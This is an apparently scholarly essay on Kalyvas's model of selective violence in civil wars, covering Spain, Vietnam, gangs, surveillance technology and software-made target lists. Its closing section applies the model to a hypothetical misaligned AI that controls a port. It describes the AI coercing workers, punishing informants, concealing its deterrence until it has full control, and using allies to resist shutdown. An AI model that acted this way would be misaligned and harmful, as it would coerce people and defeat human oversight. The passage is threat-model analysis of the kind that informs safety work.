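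Hypothesis 5 is that neither side is likely to kill selectively at parity. The Greek and Viet Cong results support it and count against the security dilemma and other theories that predict the most killing there. However, "less killing than in the dominant zone" is a safer description of parity than "quiet". Coding errors could account for some of the recorded killing at parity. If insurgents kill in 10 percent of zone 4 villages and in no villages at parity, but one in five villages coded as parity really belongs in zone 4, the data will show killings in 2 percent of the villages coded as parity. Errors on that scale might explain a few deaths, but not why the South Vietnamese government concentrated its selective violence on contested areas.

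The evidence for Hypothesis 2, at least as it applies to total control, is harder to interpret because the prediction is partly built into the measure. In Kalyvas's coding of the Argolid, government troops and officials moved freely day and night in both zones 1 and 2. A village counted as zone 1 rather than zone 2 only if the insurgents had never had a secret organisation there or the government had completely destroyed it. Balcells points out that if a place belongs to zone 1 because it has no enemies left, the absence of killing there follows from the definition of the category.

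Suppose the government kills eight members of a village's secret organisation in May and the rest flee. The eight deaths fall in zone 1 if the coder classifies the village by its condition at the end of the month, and in zone 2 if the coder uses its condition at the start. Using the start of the month is better, but it guarantees that the last killings needed to establish total control never count against the prediction.

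Balcells also argues that the prediction should fail if armed actors look further ahead. An actor that wants to eliminate future as well as present opponents has reason to collect names where it has total control, because people there can inform safely. Barrancabermeja's paramilitaries did kill in areas they controlled, though partly for reasons other than stopping defection. The evidence therefore best supports a narrow version of the hypothesis, that insurgents kill less to stop defection once their control is complete. The Vietnamese data support this version but do not rule out killing for other purposes.

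Under Hypothesis 3, the weaker side should find it hard to kill selectively and be more likely to kill indiscriminately. The clearest evidence for the second part is the heavy bombing of hamlets fully controlled by the Viet Cong. However, bombing was one of the few ways the government could reach those hamlets, so it might have bombed them even if it had known exactly who its enemies were. The bombing could also have been a cause of Viet Cong control rather than a result, because Kocher and colleagues found that bombing shifted control towards the Viet Cong.

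Suppose the government bombs 20 of the 100 hamlets in zone 4 and 20 of the 100 in zone 5, and 10 of the bombed zone 4 hamlets then fall fully under Viet Cong control, which moves them into zone 5. A researcher who measures control afterwards will count 10 bombed hamlets out of 90 in zone 4, or 11 percent, and 30 out of 110 in zone 5, or 27 percent, even though the government bombed both zones at the same rate. Measuring control before the bombing avoids this error. The first part of the hypothesis, that weak actors can't kill selectively, does worse, since Israel, the South Vietnamese government and the Colombian paramilitaries all killed selectively in areas their enemies largely controlled.

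Violence in Barrancabermeja became more selective as the fight for the city went on, especially on the paramilitary side. This gives some support to Hypothesis 1, that armed actors learn to replace indiscriminate violence with selective violence. But the paramilitaries were also taking over neighbourhoods during those years, and under Hypothesis 3 their growing control would produce the same change even if they had learned nothing. A proper test of learning would compare neighbourhoods in the same zone early and late in the campaign.

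## Wars and places where the model needs changing

The five-zone model describes a war without front lines between two armed actors that differ only in how much control they have. Civilians judge their risks by who holds the village today. Few wars fit this description completely. Kalyvas lists most of these simplifications in the theory chapters that begin with *A Theory of Irregular War I*, and says that cases where the model fails are especially useful. He also assumes that most people put survival first and takes control as given, though Kikuta and colleagues have since dropped the second assumption. Ethnic loyalty can limit collaboration, and so can communities that refuse to help any side.

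### Killing behind the front lines

Kalyvas and Laia Balcells published a count in 2008 showing that more than half of the civil wars of the previous sixty years were not guerrilla wars. In some of these wars, such as Sierra Leone's, both sides were weak. Kalyvas expects a lot of indiscriminate violence in such cases, because neither side can build the local administration that selective violence requires.

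In some wars, two armies faced each other across front lines. Away from the front, each army fully controlled its own territory, so the model would predict little selective killing there. Yet in the Spanish Civil War, both sides carried out executions far behind the lines, and historians estimate that the two sides deliberately killed about 122,000 civilians in total.

Balcells's 2017 book *Rivalry and Revenge* opens with an example from La Cerdanya, a Catalan county on the French border. From July 1936 to May 1937, anarchist militiamen under a single leader patrolled the area for the Republican side. They executed more than thirty people in the town of Puigcerdà and three in Bellver, the second-largest place in the county. They executed four people in the tiny village of Das and none in Llívia, which was about the same size. There was no fighting nearby and the Nationalists, who were trying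 to overthrow the Republic, had no forces there, so differences in control can't explain why the number of killings varied.

Balcells argues that the militia depended on whether local people helped or obstructed it. Leading citizens of Puigcerdà told the militiamen where to find right-wingers and even arrested some right-wingers themselves, while Bellver's authorities stood up to the militia. Balcells thinks the towns differed because the left had won the February 1936 election only narrowly in Puigcerdà, whereas it dominated Bellver. Where two parties are almost equal, killing opponents can decide who runs the town after the war. A party with a large majority doesn't need to kill anyone, and a small minority would have to kill too many people.

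To test this, Balcells (2010), in an article also called *Rivalry and Revenge*, collected data on executions in all 1,062 Catalan municipalities. Her measure of competition is 1 minus the square of the gap between the left's and the right's shares of the 1936 vote. It equals 1 if the vote was split 50–50, 0.96 if it was 60–40, 0.64 if it was 80–20 and 0 if everyone voted the same way. She compared municipalities, adjusting for population, trade union membership, altitude and closeness to the front, the sea and the French border.

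A municipality one standard deviation closer to an even vote had about 25 percent more executions by the left. But the closeness of the vote did not predict whether there would be any executions at all. In many places, local revolutionaries felt obliged to kill the priest but spared everybody else.

The result held when Balcells used the 1933 election instead and when she compared municipalities within the same county. Her explanation is less certain. In a town with 490 left-wing and 510 right-wing voters, the left would have to kill 21 opponents to gain a majority, but in at least three-quarters of the municipalities it executed four or fewer people. The explanation is therefore more plausible if killing a few organisers also frightened their followers into leaving or keeping quiet.

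In Balcells's study, "parity" means an evenly split vote, not evenly shared control. A Catalan town with a tied vote was still under full Republican control, so killings there don't contradict Kalyvas's prediction of little violence where control is evenly shared. They do show that his prediction of little violence under full control doesn't extend to conventional wars.

Military control seems to matter more near the front. Balcells's book predicts that there, an armed group's supporters will help it look for defectors regardless of how their town voted, because they want their side to keep the territory. In the Catalan data, the left executed about a third more people in counties that the front reached, other things being equal. The right did not kill significantly more people in those counties, but most of its executions in Catalonia came after the front had moved on.

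*Dynamics of Violence in Conventional Civil Wars*, a research summary published by the Harry Frank Guggenheim Foundation, reports that Balcells found broadly similar results in a very different conflict, the civil war in Côte d'Ivoire. Kalyvas replied in 2012 that killing in Spain still came from dealings between armed groups and civilians, as in his model, but that conventional war gave both different incentives. He describes her findings fairly, but he also concedes that behind a front line, the level of control no longer predicts where killing will occur.

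### Three or more armed actors

In the two-villager game, a government supporter who denounces a neighbour has only the insurgents to fear. When there is a third armed actor, the government may have to keep out two rivals to protect the denouncer, and the victim's family may be able to seek revenge through either one.

Whether this makes denunciation more dangerous depends on whom the third actor would avenge. Suppose the government has 40 percent of control over Vrysi, and two rebel groups, the Reds and the Greens, have 30 percent each. A villager who denounces a neighbour faces a risk of retaliation equal to the combined share of the groups that would avenge the neighbour. As before, the denouncer gains 33 if the neighbour is killed and loses 100 if killed in retaliation.

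If the Greens would punish anyone who helps the government, a government supporter who denounces a Red faces a 60 percent risk. The expected gain is 33 − 60, or −27, so the supporter keeps quiet. If the Greens don't care what happens to Reds, the risk is only 30 percent and the expected gain is 3, so the supporter denounces the Red.

When every group avenges its rivals' victims, people denounce only where their own side has more than 67 percent of control. A side is less likely to reach that level when three groups compete than when two do. If every possible division of control were equally common, nobody would denounce in about a third of two-way contests and about two-thirds of three-way contests.

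When each group avenges only its own supporters, people can start denouncing each other even though no group has half of the control. In Vrysi, Reds and Greens could denounce each other at a 30 percent risk, and government supporters could denounce either. Only people who wanted to denounce a government supporter would keep quiet, because their risk would be 40 percent.

Kalyvas replies that most local contests have only two sides in practice. The armed actors in a national war are rarely all active in the same village, and where they are, they tend to form alliances. If the Reds and Greens joined forces, Vrysi would have an ordinary 60–40 contest and nobody would denounce anyone. If the Greens joined the government, the split would be 70–30 and government supporters would start denouncing Reds.

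He made the same point in 2012, but also said future versions of the model could drop the two-actor assumption. Nicholas Barnes, who studies gangs, calls this change useful because recent civil wars have involved more armed groups (*The Enduring Influence of The Logic of Violence in Civil War*, a 2023 review article in the journal *Civil Wars*).

Researchers have little direct evidence on how much a third actor matters. The simulation by Bhavnani and colleagues added a large imbalance of power along with the third actor, and the imbalance could explain much of the result. Claire Metelits has argued that insurgents become more coercive when rivals compete with them for local resources, but Kalyvas notes that she relies more on anecdotes than on systematic data. Kalyvas's answer is probably right for many villages. A researcher can check it by finding out which groups operate in a village and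 whether any has punished people for harming another group's supporters.

### When control keeps changing hands

The model also assumes that people ignore who might rule them next and what has already been done to them. These two factors have opposite effects on denunciation.

In the earlier example of Vrysi, a possible change of control raised a government supporter's risk of retaliation to 44 percent, enough to deter anyone who valued a neighbour's death at 33 from denouncing that neighbour. But a villager whose brother died because of the neighbour might value the death at 60, and would still expect to gain 60 − 44, or 16. Frequent changes of control should therefore deter people with a boundary dispute or an unpaid debt more than they deter the bereaved. Each new ruler then gives bereaved families on one side a chance for revenge, and the resulting killings leave families on the other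 side bereaved.

The effect of past wrongs can be measured in Catalonia because the Nationalists conquered it after more than two years of Republican rule. Balcells found that the right executed more people in places where the left had earlier executed more. An increase of one standard deviation in executions by the left went with an increase of about 355 percent in executions by the right, while an increase of one standard deviation in electoral competition went with an increase of only 17 percent.

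That comparison makes revenge look more important in a typical village than it probably was. Each additional execution by the left raised the number expected from the right by 1.9 percent, so a standard deviation must have been roughly 80 executions, far more than most municipalities had. Four more executions by the left would raise the expected number by only about 8 percent. Revenge mattered more for whether the right killed anyone at all, since each execution by the left roughly halved the odds that the right would kill no one in that municipality.

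Balcells also compared 224 municipalities where the 1936 vote had been very close. The right later executed an average of 6.6 people where the left had executed at least four, and 0.5 where the left had executed one or none. Some of this difference must reflect population, because larger towns would tend to have more executions by both sides.

The Catalan case is much less useful for understanding fear of future rulers, because the Nationalists were winning the war and anyone who helped them find "reds" in 1939 had little reason to expect the Republicans to return. In a village that changes hands every few months, the desire for revenge may be just as strong, but acting on it is more dangerous.

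Kalyvas argues that civilians often can't see far enough ahead for this to matter. A man in Mozambique recalled that when RENAMO rebels arrived in 1984, they told the village that the government's side would never come back. A Greek observer wrote in 1944 that people had no idea what was happening even in the next district. People who know so little may well believe whoever holds the village, but they may also fear that the other side could return at any moment, which would make them more cautious about denouncing anyone.

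If people consider who might control their village later, they should make fewer denunciations in zones 2 and 4 when control is unstable. This complicates Kalyvas's inference that wars with frequent shifts of control are deadlier because villages spend more time in those zones. Which effect is larger may depend on how quickly control changes. People have time to feel safe under a garrison that stays for two years, but not under one that might leave next month.

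Kristine Eck and Lisa Hultman argue that rebels who are losing ground attack civilians to improve their future bargaining position, expecting people to blame the government for failing to protect civilians. Kalyvas points out that his account also predicts more violence by a losing side, since preventing defection becomes more urgent during a retreat. The choice of victims could help distinguish the two explanations, because rebels who want to stop defection should target suspected defectors, while rebels who want to embarrass the government can kill almost anyone it is supposed to protect.

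### Armed groups that behave differently

In the model, any two groups with the same level of control face the same decision. Jeremy Weinstein argues that a group's behaviour depends on how it recruits. Groups with plenty of money attract opportunists, who abuse civilians and kill indiscriminately. Poorer groups have to recruit through shared beliefs or identities, so they attract more committed members, who treat civilians with more restraint. Amelia Hoover, who studied El Salvador, puts more weight on ideology, particularly on how groups train and educate their fighters.

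In an earlier example, villagers in zone 2 made sixteen accusations, seven of them true. A group whose officers investigate accusations might kill eight people. Looters might kill all sixteen of the accused, plus ten more people who refused to hand over their animals. The level of control is the same, but the looters kill more than three times as many people. They can also rob and kill at parity, where they have no informants, so their violence may not follow the predicted curve at all.

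Kalyvas accepts that groups differ and thinks the model can account for this by including how each group collects information and prevents defection. That seems right for a group that checks accusations more carefully. It is less helpful for explaining the looters' ten extra victims, whose deaths had nothing to do with defection.

The Spanish evidence suggests two limits on explaining violence by discipline. The same militia killed many people in Puigcerdà and few in Bellver, so its character can't explain the difference between the two places. Discipline also doesn't guarantee restraint. Historians describe the Nationalist army as tightly organised, yet by the estimate Balcells cites, the Nationalists killed 84,095 civilians and the left killed 37,843. The comparison is rough because the Nationalists eventually held the whole country, but it suggests that discipline makes fighters follow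 whatever orders they are given.

### Gangs, rivals and the police

Researchers began to apply Kalyvas's work to organised crime around 2013, judging by the early examples in Barnes's review. Gangs also have an identification problem, since residents could inform on them to the police or a rival gang.

Barnes notes in *Criminal Politics* (2017) that criminal organisations, unlike insurgents, don't seek to replace the state or break away from it. The five-zone scale assumes that one side's gain in control is the other's loss, but a gang can run a neighbourhood for decades while the police raid it every week and leave.

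In *Inside Criminalized Governance*, Barnes (2025) studies how gangs rule favelas, the informal neighbourhoods of Rio de Janeiro. His evidence includes three years of fieldwork, more than 200 interviews and 20,000 anonymous denunciations of gang members to a hotline. He argues that gangs respond differently to rivals than to the police. A rival gang threatens to take the territory and kill or expel everyone in the gang that holds it. The police usually make arrests, seize drugs or weapons, and leave.

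When a rival is trying to invade, Barnes expects a gang to question and expel outsiders, display its weapons and brutally punish anyone it suspects of betrayal. When the main danger is a police raid, the gang needs residents to hide its members or at least say nothing, so it offers them help. One gang member whom Barnes calls Severino spent most days on a street corner between a police station and a rival gang's territory. He watched who came and went, and residents asked him for medicine, money for diapers and help with family disputes.

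The defection calculus shows how a gang can discourage residents from informing the police by helping them. Suppose a successful tip is worth 20 to a resident, the penalty for being caught is 100, and a hotline keeps the chance of being caught down to 10 percent. Informing then has an expected value of 0.9 × 20 − 0.1 × 100, or 8. If the gang provides help worth 10 that would end if the tip succeeded, the value falls to 0.9 × (20 − 10) − 0.1 × 100, or −1, and the resident keeps quiet. This small benefit matters because the risk of informing is already low. A gang that can catch nearly every informer has little need to offer help.

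The two threats can occur together or separately. A gang facing both a dangerous neighbour and frequent police raids should be harsh and generous, while one facing only the dangerous neighbour should be harsh but not generous. A gang facing neither threat should mostly leave residents alone and give them little. The last prediction resembles Kalyvas's Hypothesis 2, since a gang with no rival has little need for violent punishment.

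Barnes and Kalyvas may disagree about the most contested places. Barnes expects coercion to be most extreme when a rival is actively attacking, while Kalyvas expects little selective killing where control is evenly split. But a gang under attack may still hold most of its territory, which would put it in the equivalent of zone 2 or 4. A better test would compare streets mostly held by a gang under attack with streets that both gangs enter equally often. Killings over drug debts would have to be counted separately, because a gang may commit them whether or not it fears informers.

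### How each condition changes the curve

The Catalan study provides systematic evidence for the effects of front lines and earlier killings. The other entries are mostly predictions based on the arguments and examples above.

| Condition | Part of the model it changes | Expected effect on the curve |
|---|---|---|
| Stable front lines | Armed actors depend less on information about defectors | No curve behind the lines; more killing where prewar votes were close |
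| Two weak sides | Neither can organise selective violence | Lower peaks and more indiscriminate violence |
| A third actor that avenges its rivals' supporters | Denouncers face more retaliation | A wider quiet area in the middle |
| A third actor that avenges only its own supporters | Denouncers may face less retaliation | Possible killing where no side has half of the control |
| People expect control to change | Denouncers fear the next ruler | Lower peaks in zones 2 and 4 |
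| Earlier killings in the village | Bereaved families value revenge more | Higher peaks and possibly some killing at parity |
| Undisciplined fighters | Killing no longer depends on stopping defection | More killing in every zone and less distinct peaks |
| A gang facing an invading rival | Fear of betrayal outweighs concern for residents | More killing by the gang under attack; unclear at parity |
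| A gang facing only police raids | Help for residents partly replaces threats | Less killing of suspected informers |

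## How surveillance technology changes the model

In the chapters starting with *A Theory of Irregular War I*, Kalyvas argues that direct monitoring requires an extensive administration, which an armed actor can't run in a place it doesn't control. The Japanese army in wartime China, for example, could detect resistance groups early only in areas that the Chinese Communists rated as enemy-occupied or weak. Elsewhere, an armed actor depends on neighbours for information, which they withhold where the two sides have equal control.

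Kalyvas quotes the writer Kevin Toolis, who judged that the human informer was still Britain's most powerful weapon in Northern Ireland, despite all the electronic hardware of the twentieth century.

A government that can read phone and internet traffic may be able to monitor a village where it has no police. This requires control of the network, which it may get from the capital. If the traffic is enough to identify defectors, the government's information falls less steeply as it loses ground, which removes much of the reason to expect little selective killing where the two sides have equal control. Territorial control still affects information, because whoever holds the ground around a phone tower can interfere with it. In Afghanistan, the Taliban ordered phone companies to turn off their towers at night so that villagers couldn't call in tips.

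### Internet access and targeted killing in Syria

Syria's government could monitor the internet and shut it off. In 2011, the country's access depended mainly on one state-owned provider. The government also used commercial spyware and detained people to get their Facebook and Twitter passwords.

Gohdes (2020), in *Repression Technology*, argued that governments that control internet access face a trade-off. An open internet helps their opponents organise, but it also helps the government identify them. Cutting access makes organising harder but leaves the government with less information about individuals, so more of its violence should be untargeted. Gohdes expected surveillance to make the most difference in areas the government did not fully control.

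To test this, Gohdes used text-classification software to sort records of government killings into targeted and untargeted, and compared them with internet access in different parts of Syria. Killings tended to be targeted where people had access and untargeted where the government had slowed or cut it. *Repression in the Digital Age* (Gohdes 2023) added evidence from Iran and a worldwide comparison of internet outages and repression. In a CPH Tech Policy Brief summarizing the book, Gohdes reports that digital surveillance mattered less where the Syrian government could gather intelligence in more traditional ways, such as through forces on the ground. We would expect this if surveillance replaces informers.

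The evidence is weaker on whether internet access caused the difference. The government may have decided to shell a town and cut the internet first so that its opponents couldn't coordinate or publish videos. In that case, the killing would have been untargeted even with the internet on. Gohdes did find that large shutdowns coincided with military offensives. The weaker pattern in government-held areas doesn't rule out this explanation, since the government had little reason to shell places it already held.

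Shutdowns might also affect the records. A researcher needs to know something about how a victim died to classify the killing as targeted, and witnesses without internet access may report only a name. Even so, the Syrian evidence fits the exceptions found in Vietnam, Israel and Barrancabermeja, where incumbents with good sources of their own killed selectively in places they did not control.

### Mobile phones in Iraq and Africa

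Phone towers allow a cleaner comparison, because companies often build them for commercial reasons and at unpredictable times. *Is the Phone Mightier Than the Sword?* (Shapiro and Weidmann, 2015) compares the locations and starting dates of 2,416 towers in Iraq with 168,730 insurgent attacks on Coalition and Iraqi government forces between 2004 and 2009. Disputes over who owned a site often delayed construction, and the companies' engineers said that violence rarely changed their plans.

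New cellphone towers reduced attacks. In the strictest comparison between districts, an extra 1.8 towers in one month led to 1.1 fewer attacks in the next, a fall of about 10 percent. The effect faded after about two months. Shapiro and Weidmann also compared towers that brought coverage to new areas with towers that mostly added capacity, over the 120 days before and after each one started working. New coverage reduced nearby attacks by about 40 percent, while extra capacity made little difference. Bombings fell most clearly, even though insurgents could use phones to set off bombs.

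The two scales help separate the effect of tips from that of interception. Intercepted calls should mainly help an army catch senior insurgents who operate over a wide area, which would reduce attacks across a district but not especially near the new tower. Tips from residents should reduce attacks near the tower as well. Shapiro and Weidmann found reductions at both scales, with the largest in Sunni areas, where they thought informing in person had been most dangerous. They cautiously concluded that safer informing explained most of the effect. This is plausible, but intercepted calls could also lead a patrol to a bomb team near the tower, so the comparison can't fully separate tips from interception.

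In *Technology and Collective Action*, Pierskalla and Hollenbach (2013) found that phone coverage had the opposite effect in Africa. They divided the continent into 10,674 squares, each about 55 kilometres across, and compared phone coverage in 2007 with deadly organised violence in 2008. Coverage raised the chance of violence in an otherwise average square from about 1 percent to 1.5 percent in their simplest model, and by one to three percentage points in others. When they followed the same squares for three years, gaining coverage raised the chance of violence by about 1.2 percentage points. They argue that phones help rebels to coordinate attacks and keep track of one another.

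They also tried to isolate the differences in coverage that came from how well each country regulated its economy. This gave an estimated effect of 18 to 29 percentage points, which is hard to believe when only 3.3 percent of squares had any violence. Countries with better regulation probably differ in other ways that affect violence or its reporting.

Reporting bias is a problem for the whole study. *A Closer Look at Reporting Bias in Conflict Event Data* (Weidmann 2015) points out that phones may affect whether anyone reports an attack as well as whether it happens. Suppose 4 percent of squares have a deadly attack, both among those with phone coverage and among those without. If journalists hear about three-quarters of the attacks in squares with coverage and half of those elsewhere, their reports will show violence in 3 percent of squares with coverage and 2 percent of the others. Weidmann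 compared news reports with military records and found that better reporting explained part of the apparent effect of phones. The pattern in the African data was consistent with reporting bias producing much of the original result.

Pierskalla and Hollenbach had anticipated this objection. They argued that their data included only events with at least one death and drew on many kinds of sources, and that the effect was weaker far from national capitals, where they would have expected reporting bias to make it stronger. These points are reasonable, but the Iraqi result is more convincing because it is based on military records and a better comparison group.

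Phones could have different effects in different wars. In *Coordination and security*, Shapiro and Siegel note that insurgents in Afghanistan and India attacked phone networks, while those in Iraq threatened phone companies that did not maintain their networks well enough. They suggest that phones help both antigovernment groups and the government's side, so the overall effect depends on which benefits more. Shapiro and Weidmann expect phones to reduce insurgent attacks only where the government can act on what it learns, and many African governments can't.

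Neither study tests the five-zone curve, because the Iraqi study excludes the attacks on civilians that its records identify, and the African study combines battles with killings of civilians.

### Safer informing and less need for informers

When a villager denounces a neighbour by phoning the army from home, the victim's family is less likely to find out who did it. In the two-villager game, a government supporter denounces a neighbour if the risk of retaliation is below 33 percent. Without phones, the risk at parity is 50 percent, so the supporter keeps quiet. If families can identify only two in five callers, the risk falls to 20 percent, and the expected gain from denouncing is 33 − 20, or 13.

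In the version of the game where the risk of denouncing someone equals the other side's share of control, government supporters denounce people only where the government has more than 67 percent of control. If phones hid three in five callers, government supporters would denounce people wherever the government had more than about 18 percent. If insurgent supporters could call the guerrillas just as safely, both sides would receive denunciations at most levels of control, including an even split.

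Surveillance can let an army identify people who help the guerrillas without a tip from a civilian. If the army can read the miller's messages to the guerrillas, it doesn't need a neighbour to name him, so the neighbour's fear of the miller's family no longer protects the miller. Surveillance can also make phones less useful to the insurgents' own informers, since a call to the guerrillas may expose the caller.

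The two effects probably lead to different mistakes. Anonymous calls make it easier to denounce someone out of spite, because the victim's family is less likely to find out who called. Surveillance is more likely to implicate people who have innocent contact with insurgents, such as a shopkeeper who sells phone credit to everyone in the village, including guerrillas. Insurgents can prevent calls by shutting down a cell tower, and they may be able to avoid surveillance by leaving their phones behind and sending messengers.

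Records of tips could help a researcher tell the effects apart. If phones mainly make informing safer, the army should receive more tips from villages at parity after a tower starts working. If phones mainly help with surveillance, the army could identify more people there without receiving more tips.

### Moving the killing into parity

Kikuta and colleagues' short model can show how better identification might change the curve. They assume, for simplicity, that an army picks the right suspect with a probability equal to its share of control. One way to represent surveillance is to use the square root of that share instead. An army with 49 percent control would then identify the defector 70 percent of the time.

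In the earlier example where parity was peaceful, the army killed its suspect if the chance of being right was above 0.67, and the villager defected if that chance was no higher than 0.80. Surveillance doesn't change these thresholds, but the army now reaches them with less control. The chance of being right is now the square root of control, so it reaches 0.67 at 44 percent control and 0.80 at 64 percent. The army therefore kills where its control is between these two levels, a range that includes parity.

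| Chance of identifying the defector | Range of control where the army kills | What happens at parity |
|---|---|---|
| Equal to control | 0.67 to 0.80 | The villager defects and the army lets its suspect go |
| Square root of control | 0.44 to 0.64 | The villager defects and the army kills its suspect |
| Fourth root of control | 0.20 to 0.41 | The villager stays loyal |

This result is derived from the model, not from empirical evidence, and Kikuta and colleagues do not make this calculation. The square root is just a convenient curve that raises the army's chances everywhere except at zero and full control, so the direction of the change is more informative than the exact numbers.

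In the second row, killing stops where the army has 75 percent of control, which is where it used to be most likely. The army now identifies defectors there 87 percent of the time, so the villager no longer dares to defect. In the last row, where surveillance is better still, parity is peaceful again because the villager knows the army could find a defector there. This is different from Kalyvas's reason for peace at parity. The killing has moved into villages that the insurgents mostly control.

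If the guerrillas have equally good surveillance, both sides kill where the army has between 44 and 56 percent of control, and the two peaks in violence merge into one around parity. If only the army has good surveillance, its peak moves, but the guerrillas still kill where the army has 20 to 33 percent of control. This second pattern resembles the evidence from wars with a much stronger incumbent, though the model doesn't show that surveillance caused the pattern in those wars.

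The result also depends on villagers knowing how closely the army is watching. If the army keeps its surveillance secret and villagers think the chance of capture still equals the army's level of control, they keep defecting until control reaches 80 percent, while the army starts killing at 44 percent. The range where people die is almost twice as wide as it would be if villagers knew about the surveillance. An army that wants to deter defection therefore has a reason to publicize its surveillance abilities, although this may also teach the guerrillas how to avoid them.

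The model assumes that an army can kill anyone it identifies. But an army with 44 percent control may know who is helping the guerrillas and still be unable to reach them without a raid or an air strike.

### Target lists made by software

Armies can also use software to turn surveillance data into lists of suspects. In April 2024, the Israeli magazine *+972* reported that the Israeli army had used a system called Lavender to rate how likely people in Gaza were to belong to an armed group. The report relied on six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers. They said the system had marked as many as 37,000 people, and that a sample check had found about 10 percent of the names to be wrong. Some said they spent about twenty seconds on each name before approving a strike, mainly to confirm that the target was male.

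The Israeli army denied using artificial intelligence to identify militants or predict whether a person was one. It said its software helped analysts cross-reference intelligence, and that analysts had to examine each target independently.

Most of the people on such a list are supposed to be full-time fighters, whom the five-zone model doesn't cover. But it does cover part-time helpers, and civilians whom the army deliberately kills because it wrongly believes they are fighters. Whether such killings are selective depends on what the software measures and what the army does with the result. Using software doesn't in itself make them indiscriminate, and neither does naming the wrong person. A score based on a person's own messages to a guerrilla commander could support selective violence, but one based mostly on age, sex and neighbourhood would select people for the groups they belong to,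 even if each person had a separate score. If a reviewer checks only that the target is male, the army is relying almost entirely on the software to establish guilt.

An error rate measured in one place may also be badly wrong in another. Suppose a program flags 90 percent of the people who help the insurgents and 1 percent of everyone else. In a town of 10,000 people with 200 helpers, it flags 180 helpers and 98 others, so about 65 percent of the people flagged are helpers. If the town has only 20 helpers, it flags 18 of them and about 100 others, so only about 15 percent are helpers. Kalyvas describes the same problem with denunciations under total control. Villagers may stop making accusations that nobody acts on, but the software will keep flagging people.

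Even an accurate list can lead to violence that gives people little reason to obey. If an army lists 100 people in the first town, 90 of whom help the insurgents, and kills them all, a helper has a 45 percent chance of dying and anyone else about 0.1 percent. If the army instead bombs the suspects at home, and each strike also kills fifteen non-helpers, the risk for non-helpers rises to about 15 percent, a third of the risk for helpers. According to *+972*, the Israeli army allowed strikes that it expected to kill fifteen or twenty civilians along with one junior militant. The army says it assesses each target individually and does not strike when it expects excessive harm to civilians.

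Relatives would face a much higher risk than average. Some might pressure a son to leave the insurgents, and others might join the insurgents after losing a child. The effect would also depend on whether survivors understood why the army had chosen its target. Kalyvas thought local agents help an armed actor look well informed even when it makes mistakes. An army that works from phone records may have no agents in the town, and the neighbours may know nothing about the messages that put someone on the list. The neighbours could reasonably conclude that the army was killing people at random, even if nine out of ten names were right.

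## What the model predicts for an AI with partial control

Software that draws up target lists still serves an army, but a misaligned AI, one that pursues goals its developers did not intend, might become an armed actor itself. This could happen if it were able to reward and punish people in some places or systems while human authorities could still do the same. Such partial control is hypothetical, and as of late 2026 nobody appears to have reported an AI that has it. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* does describe systems that make incomplete work look good and cheat on very difficult tasks without disclosing it.

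Nobody appears to have published an application of the five-zone model to AI. The predictions here are inferences from the assumptions Kalyvas makes about human armed actors in *The Logic of Violence*, and the numbers are invented. Arguments attributed to named writers on AI come from published work. Human authorities are the incumbent and the AI is the insurgent, so the AI is dominant in zone 4 and has total control in zone 5.

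### Conditions for the model to apply

The five-zone model applies only if the AI needs something from people, even if only their silence. Goldstein's *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* covers AIs with roughly human-level power and excludes far stronger ones, because strategic models don't apply when one side is as weak as ants are against people. The five-zone model has the same limit. An AI that depends on electricians, guards and bank clerks can be harmed if they inform on it. It must also want them alive and obedient, because the model excludes campaigns that people can't escape by surrendering.

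The AI must also be able to hurt people who disobey and protect those who obey. Control of payments, electricity and communications might be enough. If not, an AI without robots would need human enforcers, who can be hard to manage. Kalyvas cites the village of Ugrak, in the Kurdish part of Turkey, where the government armed the Guclu family to fight insurgents. Families who left said their neighbours had used police powers to take better land and bigger houses, and eventually only Guclus remained. An AI that recruited local enforcers would benefit from their knowledge of their neighbours, but would probably also be drawn into their quarrels.

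An AI with partial control would also have to worry about its enforcers changing sides. The Guatemalan army dealt with this by leaving its village militias unarmed until they and the guerrillas had killed enough of each other's men to make reconciliation unlikely.

Finally, human authorities must be able to reward and punish the same people. Goldstein describes a possible civil war in which AIs live inside an existing state and fight as guerrillas, and he is especially concerned about states with weak institutions. That would be an irregular war, but he doesn't ask which civilians would help the AIs.

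### Who would help the AI

Suppose a misaligned AI runs the payroll, door locks and messages at a port with 200 staff, while police and government inspectors can still visit. To the AI, a worker who tells the inspectors what it is doing has defected.

The model implies that collaboration would depend more on the AI's power over the workers than on what they thought of it, so even workers who loathe it may obey if it can catch enough informants. In the earlier defection calculus, an ordinary person gained 20 by defecting and lost 100 if caught, so people defected if the chance of capture was below about 17 percent. If the AI can only dismiss workers and freeze their accounts, the loss from capture might be 30. The break-even chance then rises to 20/50, or 40 percent, so the AI has to catch more than twice as large a share of informants to deter ordinary workers from informing.

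Published arguments about human allies tend to start from what an AI could offer or threaten. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) quotes a scenario in which an AI gives engineering instructions to foreign governments with little to lose and promises to help them dominate the world. *Precedents for the Unprecedented* draws an analogy with Hernán Cortés, who defeated the Aztec Empire with a small force by allying with discontented subject peoples and using calibrated terror. Allies could also make an AI harder to shut down, for example by renting servers in their own names.

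The five-zone model is compatible with these arguments and also predicts where the AI would find allies. A grievance, a bribe or an emotional attachment to the AI might win over a few committed people almost anywhere. Most people would help only where the AI could both punish them for refusing and protect them from the authorities. Cortés's conquest is weak evidence for this, because it combined grievances with terror and we can't tell from one case which mattered more.

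### Where it would punish people

The AI should punish individuals most in zone 4. At the port, the AI has the upper hand in this zone, but inspectors visit often enough for a few workers to talk to them. The AI therefore has informants to deter, and other workers feel safe enough to name those informants to the AI.

The same reasoning applies to human authorities. They are dominant in zone 2, but the AI still has secret helpers there, so the authorities would receive most of the denunciations and make most of the detentions. Many accusations would probably be false, since a worker could get rid of a rival for promotion by accusing them of working for the AI.

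A port under the AI's full control (zone 5) should be calm. Goodwill and fear of punishment would both produce this calm, so an observer shouldn't take it as a sign of goodwill. An observer who initially thinks the two explanations are equally likely should still think so after years of quiet.

Zone 4 is more informative. Suppose an AI that relies on deterrence would punish someone there in 40 percent of months, while a benevolent one would appear to do so in 5 percent because of accidents and errors. If the months are independent, six months without an apparent punishment would lower the probability that the AI relies on deterrence from 50 percent to about 6 percent. However, an AI that knew about this test could hold back until it had full control.

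### Who would report it

The model predicts that people will report on the AI only where human authorities can protect them. Kalyvas quotes an account of a widow in Northern Ireland who saw her husband's killers every day but couldn't name them, because the family still lived in the area. In the Iraqi town of Tal Afar, American commanders considered asking local sheikhs to check a list of 1,400 suspected insurgent contacts. They dropped the idea because few sheikhs would confirm or deny anything in front of other Iraqis. For the same reason, inspectors would probably learn little from port workers interviewed in view of the AI's cameras.

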